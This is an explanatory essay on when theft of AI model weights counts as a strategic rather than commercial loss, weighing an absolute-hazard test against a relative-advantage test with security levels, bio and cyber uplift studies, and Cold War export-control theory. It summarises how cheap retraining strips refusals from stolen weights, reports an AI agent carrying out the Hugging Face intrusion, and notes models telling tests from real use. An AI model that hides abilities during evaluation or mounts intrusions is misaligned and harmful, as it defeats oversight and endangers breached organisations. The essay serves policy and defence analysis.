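# Absolute hazard and relative advantage: two tests of when a stolen AI model matters strategically

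## What does a thief get, and why must someone decide which thefts matter?

Stealing an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually means stealing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A government or company whose model is stolen has to decide whether the loss is commercial, like the loss of any trade secret, or strategic, meaning that it affects national security. There are two main tests for deciding this. Under the absolute hazard test, a theft matters strategically if the stolen model can do something dangerous, regardless of what others already have. Under the relative advantage test, it matters if the theft gives a rival state an advantage it didn't already have.

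A developer faces the same decision before any theft. Protection against the most capable states is expensive and slows research, so the developer cannot give it to every model and needs a way to choose which models get it.

### What the weights allow

Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability anywhere at the time, takes a great deal of computing power, data and engineering skill. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, would then need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure that exists before training begins. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens at the time, tokens being the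 word fragments that language models process. The architecture contains much less information than the weights and is harder to protect, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. Running costs grow with use, so a small group could put a few thousand questions to a stolen model, but serving it to millions of people would take the resources of a large company or a state.

A stolen copy is also outside the developer's usual controls. When customers use a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, their requests pass through servers that the developer runs or supervises. The developer can watch for misuse, block a request, close an account or fix a flaw for every user at once. None of that works on a copy in someone else's data centre. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of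 a developer's systems, as taking the model entirely out of the developer's control. The thief can alter the copy, sell it or post it online, and nobody can recall it. The developer still has its original and may not notice the theft.

Safeguards are the part of a model that a thief can most easily change. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because of training late in its development, which a little more training can undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing power, using a cheap form of retraining called LoRA. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to a closed model through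 the developer's own customisation service, so an attacker does not strictly need the weights. However, the developer cannot shut down a stolen copy as it can a service.

Llama 2 is an old model now, and researchers have since looked for safeguards that survive tampering. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes one of the more promising approaches, filtering harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. It is still uncertain whether any of these methods would withstand a determined attacker.

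### Other ways to lose a capability

In adversarial distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions through its ordinary interface, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them without permission. The new model acquires part of the original's ability but none of its weights. RAND includes distillation among 38 routes of attack on a model. Some defences against it, such as limiting how many queries one account can make and monitoring for suspicious ones, differ from those against a break-in. A distiller has to query the model repeatedly and risks detection each time, while a thief who wants the weights has to succeed only once.

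A rival can also steal training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a method does not get a working model and must still find the chips and data to train one. But the thief can use the method in every later model, whereas stolen weights stay the same and become outdated. Methods are also harder to guard, because an employee can reveal one in conversation, while a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and a defender can watch for a transfer of that size. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, since a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques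 behind them.

Finally, a developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. These open-weight models are often called "open source", though most of their developers keep the training code and data private. Like theft, publication is irreversible and lets users strip out the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen closed weights to pose similar risks, made worse because closed models are more capable on average and a thief has no reputation, customers or legal department to encourage restraint. An open release reaches everyone at once, including people who build defences, whereas a thief can keep a stolen model secret and use it alone.

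### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as a theft, and Bengio and colleagues do name the two separately. The distinction makes little difference to what an adversary ends up holding.

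The closest case since then involved Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. On October 6, 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. It said at first that it had detected no access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9 it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, says the intruders reached incomplete model weights. Investigators attributed the attack to a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and no report describes any of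 them as a frontier model.

Another intrusion that year, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was unusual because an autonomous AI agent system carried it out from start to finish. According to the company's notice, which appears as OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The notice does not mention stolen frontier weights.

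As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. That is weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A state that had stolen a frontier model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

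### Why developers cannot guard every model

RAND based its study on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing a system that could probably stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
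|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights; two independent layers of security |
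| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

The lower levels consist mostly of good ordinary practice. From SL4 upwards, RAND expected much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and added that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. These higher levels are hard to reach partly because a commercial model has to be online to earn money and researchers need to work with its weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer could secure its weights only by cutting the number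 of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. A few believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while a few others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The leading companies remain well short of the upper levels. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave the newspaper a similar judgement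 on the record. Anthropic had also acknowledged in an August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, which makes the rating easier to believe, at least for Anthropic. Rosen recommended isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

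A company that takes such measures pays the whole cost, while a stolen model would mostly harm other people. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, which argues for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important priority. But public money and government attention are also limited, so someone still has to decide which assets are critical.

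RAND's scale describes how to protect a model against a given attacker, but it does not establish which thefts matter. RAND states that the levels do not in themselves imply what security anyone needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the same position on training methods. They note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, but that whether the higher levels are worth their cost depends on judgements about particular assets and adversaries, which they do not try to make.

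### The two tests in symbols

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two reasons why the theft of training methods matters beyond business: it could save an adversary years of work, and some methods might make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. The first concern underlies the relative test and the second underlies the absolute test. Both apply equally to the theft of weights. Three symbols help distinguish the two concerns.

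- *C* is the capability of the stolen model.
- *H* is the hazard threshold, the level of a named capability, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, at which a model counts as dangerous.
- *B* is the thief's baseline access, the best model that the thief could use without the theft, whether its own or an open-weight one.

A stolen model meets the absolute hazard test if *C* ≥ *H*. It meets the relative advantage test if *C* exceeds *B* by enough, for long enough, to matter between states.

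*C* should measure what a thief could get out of the model after removing its safeguards. A developer that tests the model only with its refusals intact will set *C* too low. OpenAI accounted for this when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. It adversarially retrained versions of them and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that even these did not reach its high capability thresholds. *C* also needs a separate value for each capability, because a model can be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at biology. Under the absolute test, each dangerous capability needs its own threshold *H*, and crossing any one of them is enough for the theft to matter strategically. The relative test covers a wider range of abilities, including some that are harmless in themselves but useful to an economy, an army or a research programme.

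Only the relative test depends on who the thief is. A criminal gang and a state with its own advanced AI industry have different values of *B*, so stealing the same file could give the gang a large advantage and the state almost none. *B* also rises whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model, or when the would-be thief trains or distils a better one of its own. The gap between *C* and *B* can therefore close while the stolen model stays the same, but *H* does not change when a rival catches up.

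Both tests require judgment, because someone has to choose *H* and decide how large and lasting an advantage must be to count. They also need different evidence. A developer can apply the absolute test by examining its own model, but to apply the relative test it needs to know what its rivals have, including unreleased models.

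## When is a model dangerous in itself?

A developer applying the absolute hazard test needs a hazard threshold precise enough to check a model against. "Helps with biological weapons" is too vague, because a university textbook also helps a little. A usable threshold specifies a harmful task, the skill of the person attempting it, the size of the possible harm, and a measurement that would show the model has reached the threshold.

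### The parts of a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model the company announced in April 2026, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers new ones.

| Part | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Create or obtain a known weapon and deploy it | Create or obtain a new weapon and deploy it |
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | More capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert backing |
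| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| One of the measurements | The median expert tester rates the model's help at 2 or more out of 4 | At least a third of the expert testers, and no fewer than three, rate it at 4 |

The choice of actor matters a great deal. A model that could teach a chemistry graduate what every weapons scientist already knows might meet CB-1 but be of no use to the teams in CB-2.

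Developers and researchers also differ on how much harm should count. Anthropic's threshold for regulatory purposes is more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which proposes standard criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets the level at 100 casualties. Its criteria also include reliability, meaning how often different users would succeed with the model's help. A model that helps one user in a thousand build a working weapon is less hazardous than one that helps half of them, though the first could still be a serious hazard if it had enough users.

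Even a carefully written threshold can cover models it wasn't meant to cover. Anthropic concedes that, on a literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already meet the CB-2 threshold, because they give expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive. The company meant a much larger improvement, like the one a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert, and it expects to revise the wording.

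### How evaluators measure uplift

Uplift is how much better a given actor does at a harmful task with the model than without it. If *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance without it, uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators estimate these chances from safer substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and controlled trials with human participants.

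Many automated tests are sets of difficult questions. On one set about troubleshooting virology experiments, a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists in 2025. On Anthropic's virology questions with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 against an expert average of 0.221. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat on every version of a model. But they don't measure whether a person could understand the answers and act on them, and strong models soon score so high that the questions no longer separate them. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected even when a model scores low.

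In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helps. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work through biological scenarios using a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. By the measurements in the table, these ratings signal CB-1 capability and fall well short of CB-2. Experts can follow a plan through many stages and catch mistakes that a question set would miss. But their ratings are opinions, and an expert may struggle to judge what a beginner would get from the same answer. Several of Anthropic's experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

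A controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly, because it compares people working with the model to people working without it. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, better than the Opus 4.6 group, possibly because they had four days to finish instead of three. With groups this small, it is hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of such conditions.

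### A biological example: novices in a laboratory

Someone with a good written protocol must still do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

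Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

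This is weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also skipped some real-world obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial can't show how much AI would help with those. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

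The results are very different for computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 biology novices work on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a thief with more practice might get more out of them than the participants did. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

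The two results are compatible if a beginner's main obstacle is manual and visual skill, which text conveys poorly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar contrast between digital analysis and physical work. But a threshold based on computer tasks would have classed mid-2025 models as much more dangerous than a threshold based on laboratory results would have. Those models are now well over a year old, and the review cites newer work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live, disease-causing virus. It adds that surrounding software can make a system more capable than the model alone and elicit help that the model would otherwise refuse. Someone with stolen weights could build such software without the developer's knowledge.

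Developers often have to decide whether a model is hazardous before the evidence is clear. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passes CB-1, and applied strong protections anyway. In practice, a model may count as hazardous when its developer cannot show that it is below the threshold. This rule is especially reasonable for theft, because a developer that later finds it underestimated the hazard cannot get the weights back.

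### A cyber example: Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber evaluators can test an attack much more directly, because they can let a model break into a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

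The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must string many steps together. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A developer that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the capability of the model a thief could steal a few weeks later.

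In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This anecdote comes from the developer, but it suggests that the user needs little skill, which is directly relevant to the actor specified in a threshold.

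Results from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, offer some outside support. Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6, and Mythos then identified 271 vulnerabilities in a later version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the scans covered different versions.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive use, through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons for that decision. Anthropic has since replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access, which include newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026).

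Whether Mythos Preview crossed a cyber hazard threshold depends on how the threshold is set. AISI concluded that the April version could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI also did not compare people with and without the model. This matters less than it would in biology, because the model carried out the attack by itself, and an untrained person alone would have almost no chance at a task that takes an expert 20 hours. The evidence is weakest on the size of the harm. Control of a simulated company cannot be converted into deaths or financial losses, and the damage from a real attack would depend heavily on whether the victim was a small retailer or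 a power grid.

AISI's tests were also becoming too easy. By May, Mythos Preview could solve all six of the longest problems in AISI's narrower set of tasks every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. Results like these can show that a model is above a given level, but not how far above.

### Why the thief's identity might not matter

Suppose a rival state had copied Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026. Anthropic was then trying to give defenders a head start, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. The state could have used the model against any of the affected systems, and Anthropic could not have recalled the copy.

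Within weeks, another company had a comparable model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10. A company whose network was breached using a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would still lose just as much as it would have before GPT-5.5 existed, and thieves would have a second model to target. This is the simplest argument for ignoring what rivals already have when judging whether a model is dangerous.

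The strongest form of the case concerns where a stolen copy goes next. A state might steal a model for its own use and then lose it to an insider, a criminal group or another intelligence service. Every copy is one more place from which the weights can leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its copy in any year. With *n* holders over *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is

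1 − 0.95^(*nt*).

Over three years that comes to 14% with one holder, 26% with two and 54% with five. A theft therefore raises the danger even if the thief gains nothing from the model. But the increase gets smaller as the number of holders grows, and falls to zero once somebody has published the weights.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this concern part of a broader argument for nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous technology from spreading. They fear that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Rival powers have long had a common interest in keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this interest should extend to AI models with comparable potential. They consider the spread of leaked weights irreversible. They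 suggest that publishing the weights of a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction could be a greater threat than losing them to a rival superpower. A superpower has territory to defend and can be deterred, which may not be true of a terrorist group.

There is also a practical reason for their ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could secure its systems against a superpower, a view close to that of the more pessimistic experts RAND interviewed. If so, a developer gets more from its security budget by keeping weights away from criminals and terrorists, whom it has a realistic chance of stopping. The strategy isn't purely about absolute hazard, because the same work also warns at length that a sudden advance in AI could upset the balance of power between states. But its nonproliferation part depends on what the model can do and who might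 get it, and hardly at all on which state is ahead.

How dangerous an ability is also depends on the defences against it. A new pathogen can spread faster than laboratories can develop and distribute a vaccine. In cybersecurity, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a possibly tumultuous transition. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, is less sure, because writing a patch is often easier than installing it. Some systems cannot be shut down, and some updates crash the machines they are meant to protect. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who is slow to install it. A cyber threshold may therefore have to rise as defences improve, since fewer systems will be vulnerable to the same stolen model in two years than today.

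### When the thief already has weapons programmes

The states most able to steal a frontier model often need its help least. CB-1 concerns the help a model gives to people with an undergraduate degree. A government that employs trained virologists or many hackers already has people who can do what a novice cannot, so it may gain little from a model that merely meets CB-1.

That is a good reason to set separate thresholds for different actors, as Anthropic does with CB-2, but experts may still benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, and that experts can use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Anthropic's red-teamers reported that Mythos Preview could compress weeks of reading across disciplines into one session. It was much weaker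 at original science, where a state programme looking for new weapons would most want help.

The case for a gain is stronger in cyber operations. Lohn suggests that China might want to steal Mythos because it could provide a tactical advantage, because China could not try it through an ordinary account, and because the company holding it also had a backlog of undisclosed vulnerabilities. But he also describes the risk that AI will greatly increase China's ability to break into systems as "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

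If the thief gains little from the model, the absolute test depends on the risk of the thief's copy leaking to others, and the evidence for that risk is thin. There is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model from a state that had itself stolen it. A government has little reason to give biological weapons expertise to terrorists who might use it in that government's own country, and a competent intelligence service might guard the copy better than the developer guarded the original. The leakage argument is strongest for thieves with poor security or ties to criminal groups. Even with a careful state, a small chance of a leak could matter if the harm were large enough.

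### What an absolute test still compares

The absolute hazard test is not wholly absolute, because uplift is the difference between a person's chance of success with the model and a similar person's chance without it. Judging whether a model helps people therefore requires some idea of what they can do unaided. The test does not compare one state's capabilities with another's.

Whether the test measures absolute hazard depends on its baseline. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, as did Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Both baselines leave out today's competing models, so a model's measured hazard does not fall when another developer releases a similar one.

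*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead assesses marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Before launching Beam, its developer ran a small trial with a single dangerous pathogen to test whether Beam would give a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Beam gave less help in this sample, though the difference was not statistically significant. Such a comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but even if Beam's uplift over Kimi K3 were zero, both models could still help a novice far more than the internet does, enough to exceed the hazard threshold.

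## When would a stolen model give a rival state an edge it lacks?

Comparing a model with what others already have, as Beam's developer did, can understate its hazard, but the relative advantage test does this by design, comparing the stolen model's capability, *C*, with the thief's baseline access, *B*. People who use the test often mean to compare the thief with the victim instead. The two comparisons give the same answer when a country's main rival steals its model, so the difference is easy to miss.

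### Two ways to measure the edge

Let *V* be the capability of the best model in the victim's country, whether or not its developer has released it. Before the theft, the country leads the thief by *V* − *B*. Afterwards, if the stolen model is better than anything the thief had, the lead is only *V* − *C*. The theft has therefore narrowed the lead by

(*V* − *B*) − (*V* − *C*) = *C* − *B*,

which is also the thief's gain over its own baseline.

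The two measures differ when the thief is not the main rival. Suppose the stolen model is the best in the victim's country and scores 100 on a capability scale, while the main rival's best model scores 90 and a third state's best scores 60.

| What happens | Thief's gain over its baseline | Victim's lead over its main rival |
|---|---|---|
| The main rival steals the model | 10 | Falls from 10 to 0 |
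| The third state steals it and keeps it | 40 | Stays at 10 |
| The third state steals it and passes it to the main rival | 40 | Falls from 10 to 0 |

The third state would gain four times as much from stealing the model as the main rival would. Its theft would not reduce the victim's lead over the main rival unless that rival also obtained a copy, though it might matter to the third state's neighbours. If the main rival steals a model from a company in an allied country, the leading country loses part of its lead without losing any of its own models.

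Even between direct rivals, the thief's gain and the victim's loss can differ in value. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported Defense Department estimates from the 1980s that the Soviet military would have saved $500 million to $1 billion a year by obtaining the technology that export controls denied it. The United States would then have had to spend an additional $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. These figures may be high, because the department had an interest in showing that the controls were worthwhile. But a victim could plausibly have to spend more to restore its position than the thief had saved.

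A stolen model cannot be better than the best model in the victim's country, so theft alone can help a rival catch up but not get ahead. To get ahead, the rival would have to improve the copy, run it on more computing power or use it better.

### When states care who gains more

The victim of a theft still has its model and can do everything it could before. A state that cared only about its own capability would have a commercial complaint but no strategic one. The relative test therefore assumes that states care about their position relative to others. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about when they do.

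Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 work founded structural realism, started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Nobody else will protect a state, so when it is offered a deal that benefits both sides, it has to ask who will gain more. The other side may later turn its gains into military power. Joseph Grieco defended this view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). His opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought international institutions could help states achieve it. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy makes states unwilling to cooperate.

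Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that the number of competitors matters. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose there are *n* states, and each values its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. A deal that gives *g* to each of two partners and nothing to anyone else is then worth

*g* × (1 − 1/(*n* − 1))

to each partner. With two states the deal is worth nothing, because neither gets ahead. With three it is worth half of *g*, and with eleven it is worth nine tenths, because both partners have moved ahead of everyone else. By the same reasoning, a theft by one of many rivals does little to the victim's average position.

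Grieco challenged Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal offered another proof that the result did not depend on them (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). However, averaging across rivals makes sense only if they are similarly important. Snidal accepted that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate, and the competition in frontier AI is mainly between the United States and China.

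Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' concern for relative gains by the constraints they face, not by their preferences. The important constraint is the harm a state would suffer by fighting. If that harm is small enough to make war a real option, a state has to worry that its partner will use any extra gains against it. If war would be ruinous for both, the partner's gains are less threatening and cooperation becomes possible. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay, draws a similar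 lesson from a later article by Powell, that earlier writers had confused cause and effect. On this view, a state's concern for relative gains is an effect, and one of its causes is whether military technology favours attack or defence.

Powell's argument suggests that the United States would have little to fear from a theft by a close ally, because neither country is likely to use force against the other. Nuclear weapons make a major war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which should also make small gains matter less. But states spy on each other and break into each other's networks in peacetime, and suffer little for it. The relative test is therefore best justified for capabilities that a rival can use without going to war, and for any that would let it win a war with smaller losses.

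### Lead time and the Bucy report

During the Cold War, American officials had to decide which technologies companies could sell to communist countries. A Pentagon advisory panel led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics and proposed a way to decide. The Defense Science Board published the panel's work as *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy report, which stated that the purpose of controls was to protect lead time. For a theft, lead time means how long the rival would otherwise have needed to reach the same capability.

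The panel wanted officials to estimate lead time from the receiving country's current manufacturing practice and from how fast it was advancing. Applied to a stolen model, and assuming that the thief's baseline would otherwise rise by a steady amount *g* each year, the lead time is

*L* = (*C* − *B*) / *g*.

The time a state saves by stealing a model depends on how fast its own models are improving. If the stolen model is 12 points better than the state's own, the theft saves one year if the state's models improve by 12 points a year, and four years if they improve by three.

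The panel also distinguished evolutionary advances, the small improvements that come from everyday practice, from revolutionary ones, which depart from existing methods and jump to a higher level. If both countries were on the same evolutionary track, officials were to compare what the receiver would gain immediately with what it would eventually gain from its own work and the general spread of knowledge. A follower on such a track tends to catch up anyway because the leader has to work out each step alone, which is why the panel called lead time "extremely perishable." But if the United States had made a revolutionary advance, officials were to withhold all its key elements.

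Many stolen models would count as evolutionary, at least for a close rival that builds models in much the same way. A model based on a method the rival had not discovered could save it much more time. The category also depends on the recipient. The panel recognised that many small improvements, handed over together, could amount to a revolutionary jump for a country far behind.

Model weights share features of both products and know-how, the two categories in the panel's other main distinction. The panel considered design and manufacturing know-how the most important thing to control, because nobody can take it back and the receiver can build on it. Finished products mattered less, since engineers rarely learned current manufacturing methods by taking them apart. Several panel members worked for companies that sold such products, so this conclusion calls for some caution. Stolen weights resemble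 a product because they don't include the developer's training methods, but they also resemble know-how because a thief can build on them, as Toner noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

The Bucy panel worried that technology could reach the communist bloc through neutral countries, especially Switzerland, Sweden and Austria. It therefore recommended giving non-allied countries only the technology that the United States would have been willing to give the bloc directly. A government that applied this rule to theft would assume that any copy taken by a non-allied state would reach the main rival. That precaution is reasonable because a model is a file and easy to copy, but a state that has made the effort to steal one may prefer to keep it to itself.

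### Foreign availability

Foreign availability is the export control principle that restricting an item achieves little if rivals can get an equivalent elsewhere. *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, said that controls work only if other governments whose companies have similar technology also apply them. The Bucy panel had already observed that the United States was no longer the only source of advanced products and know-how. The US export control statute of 2018 still recognises the principle.

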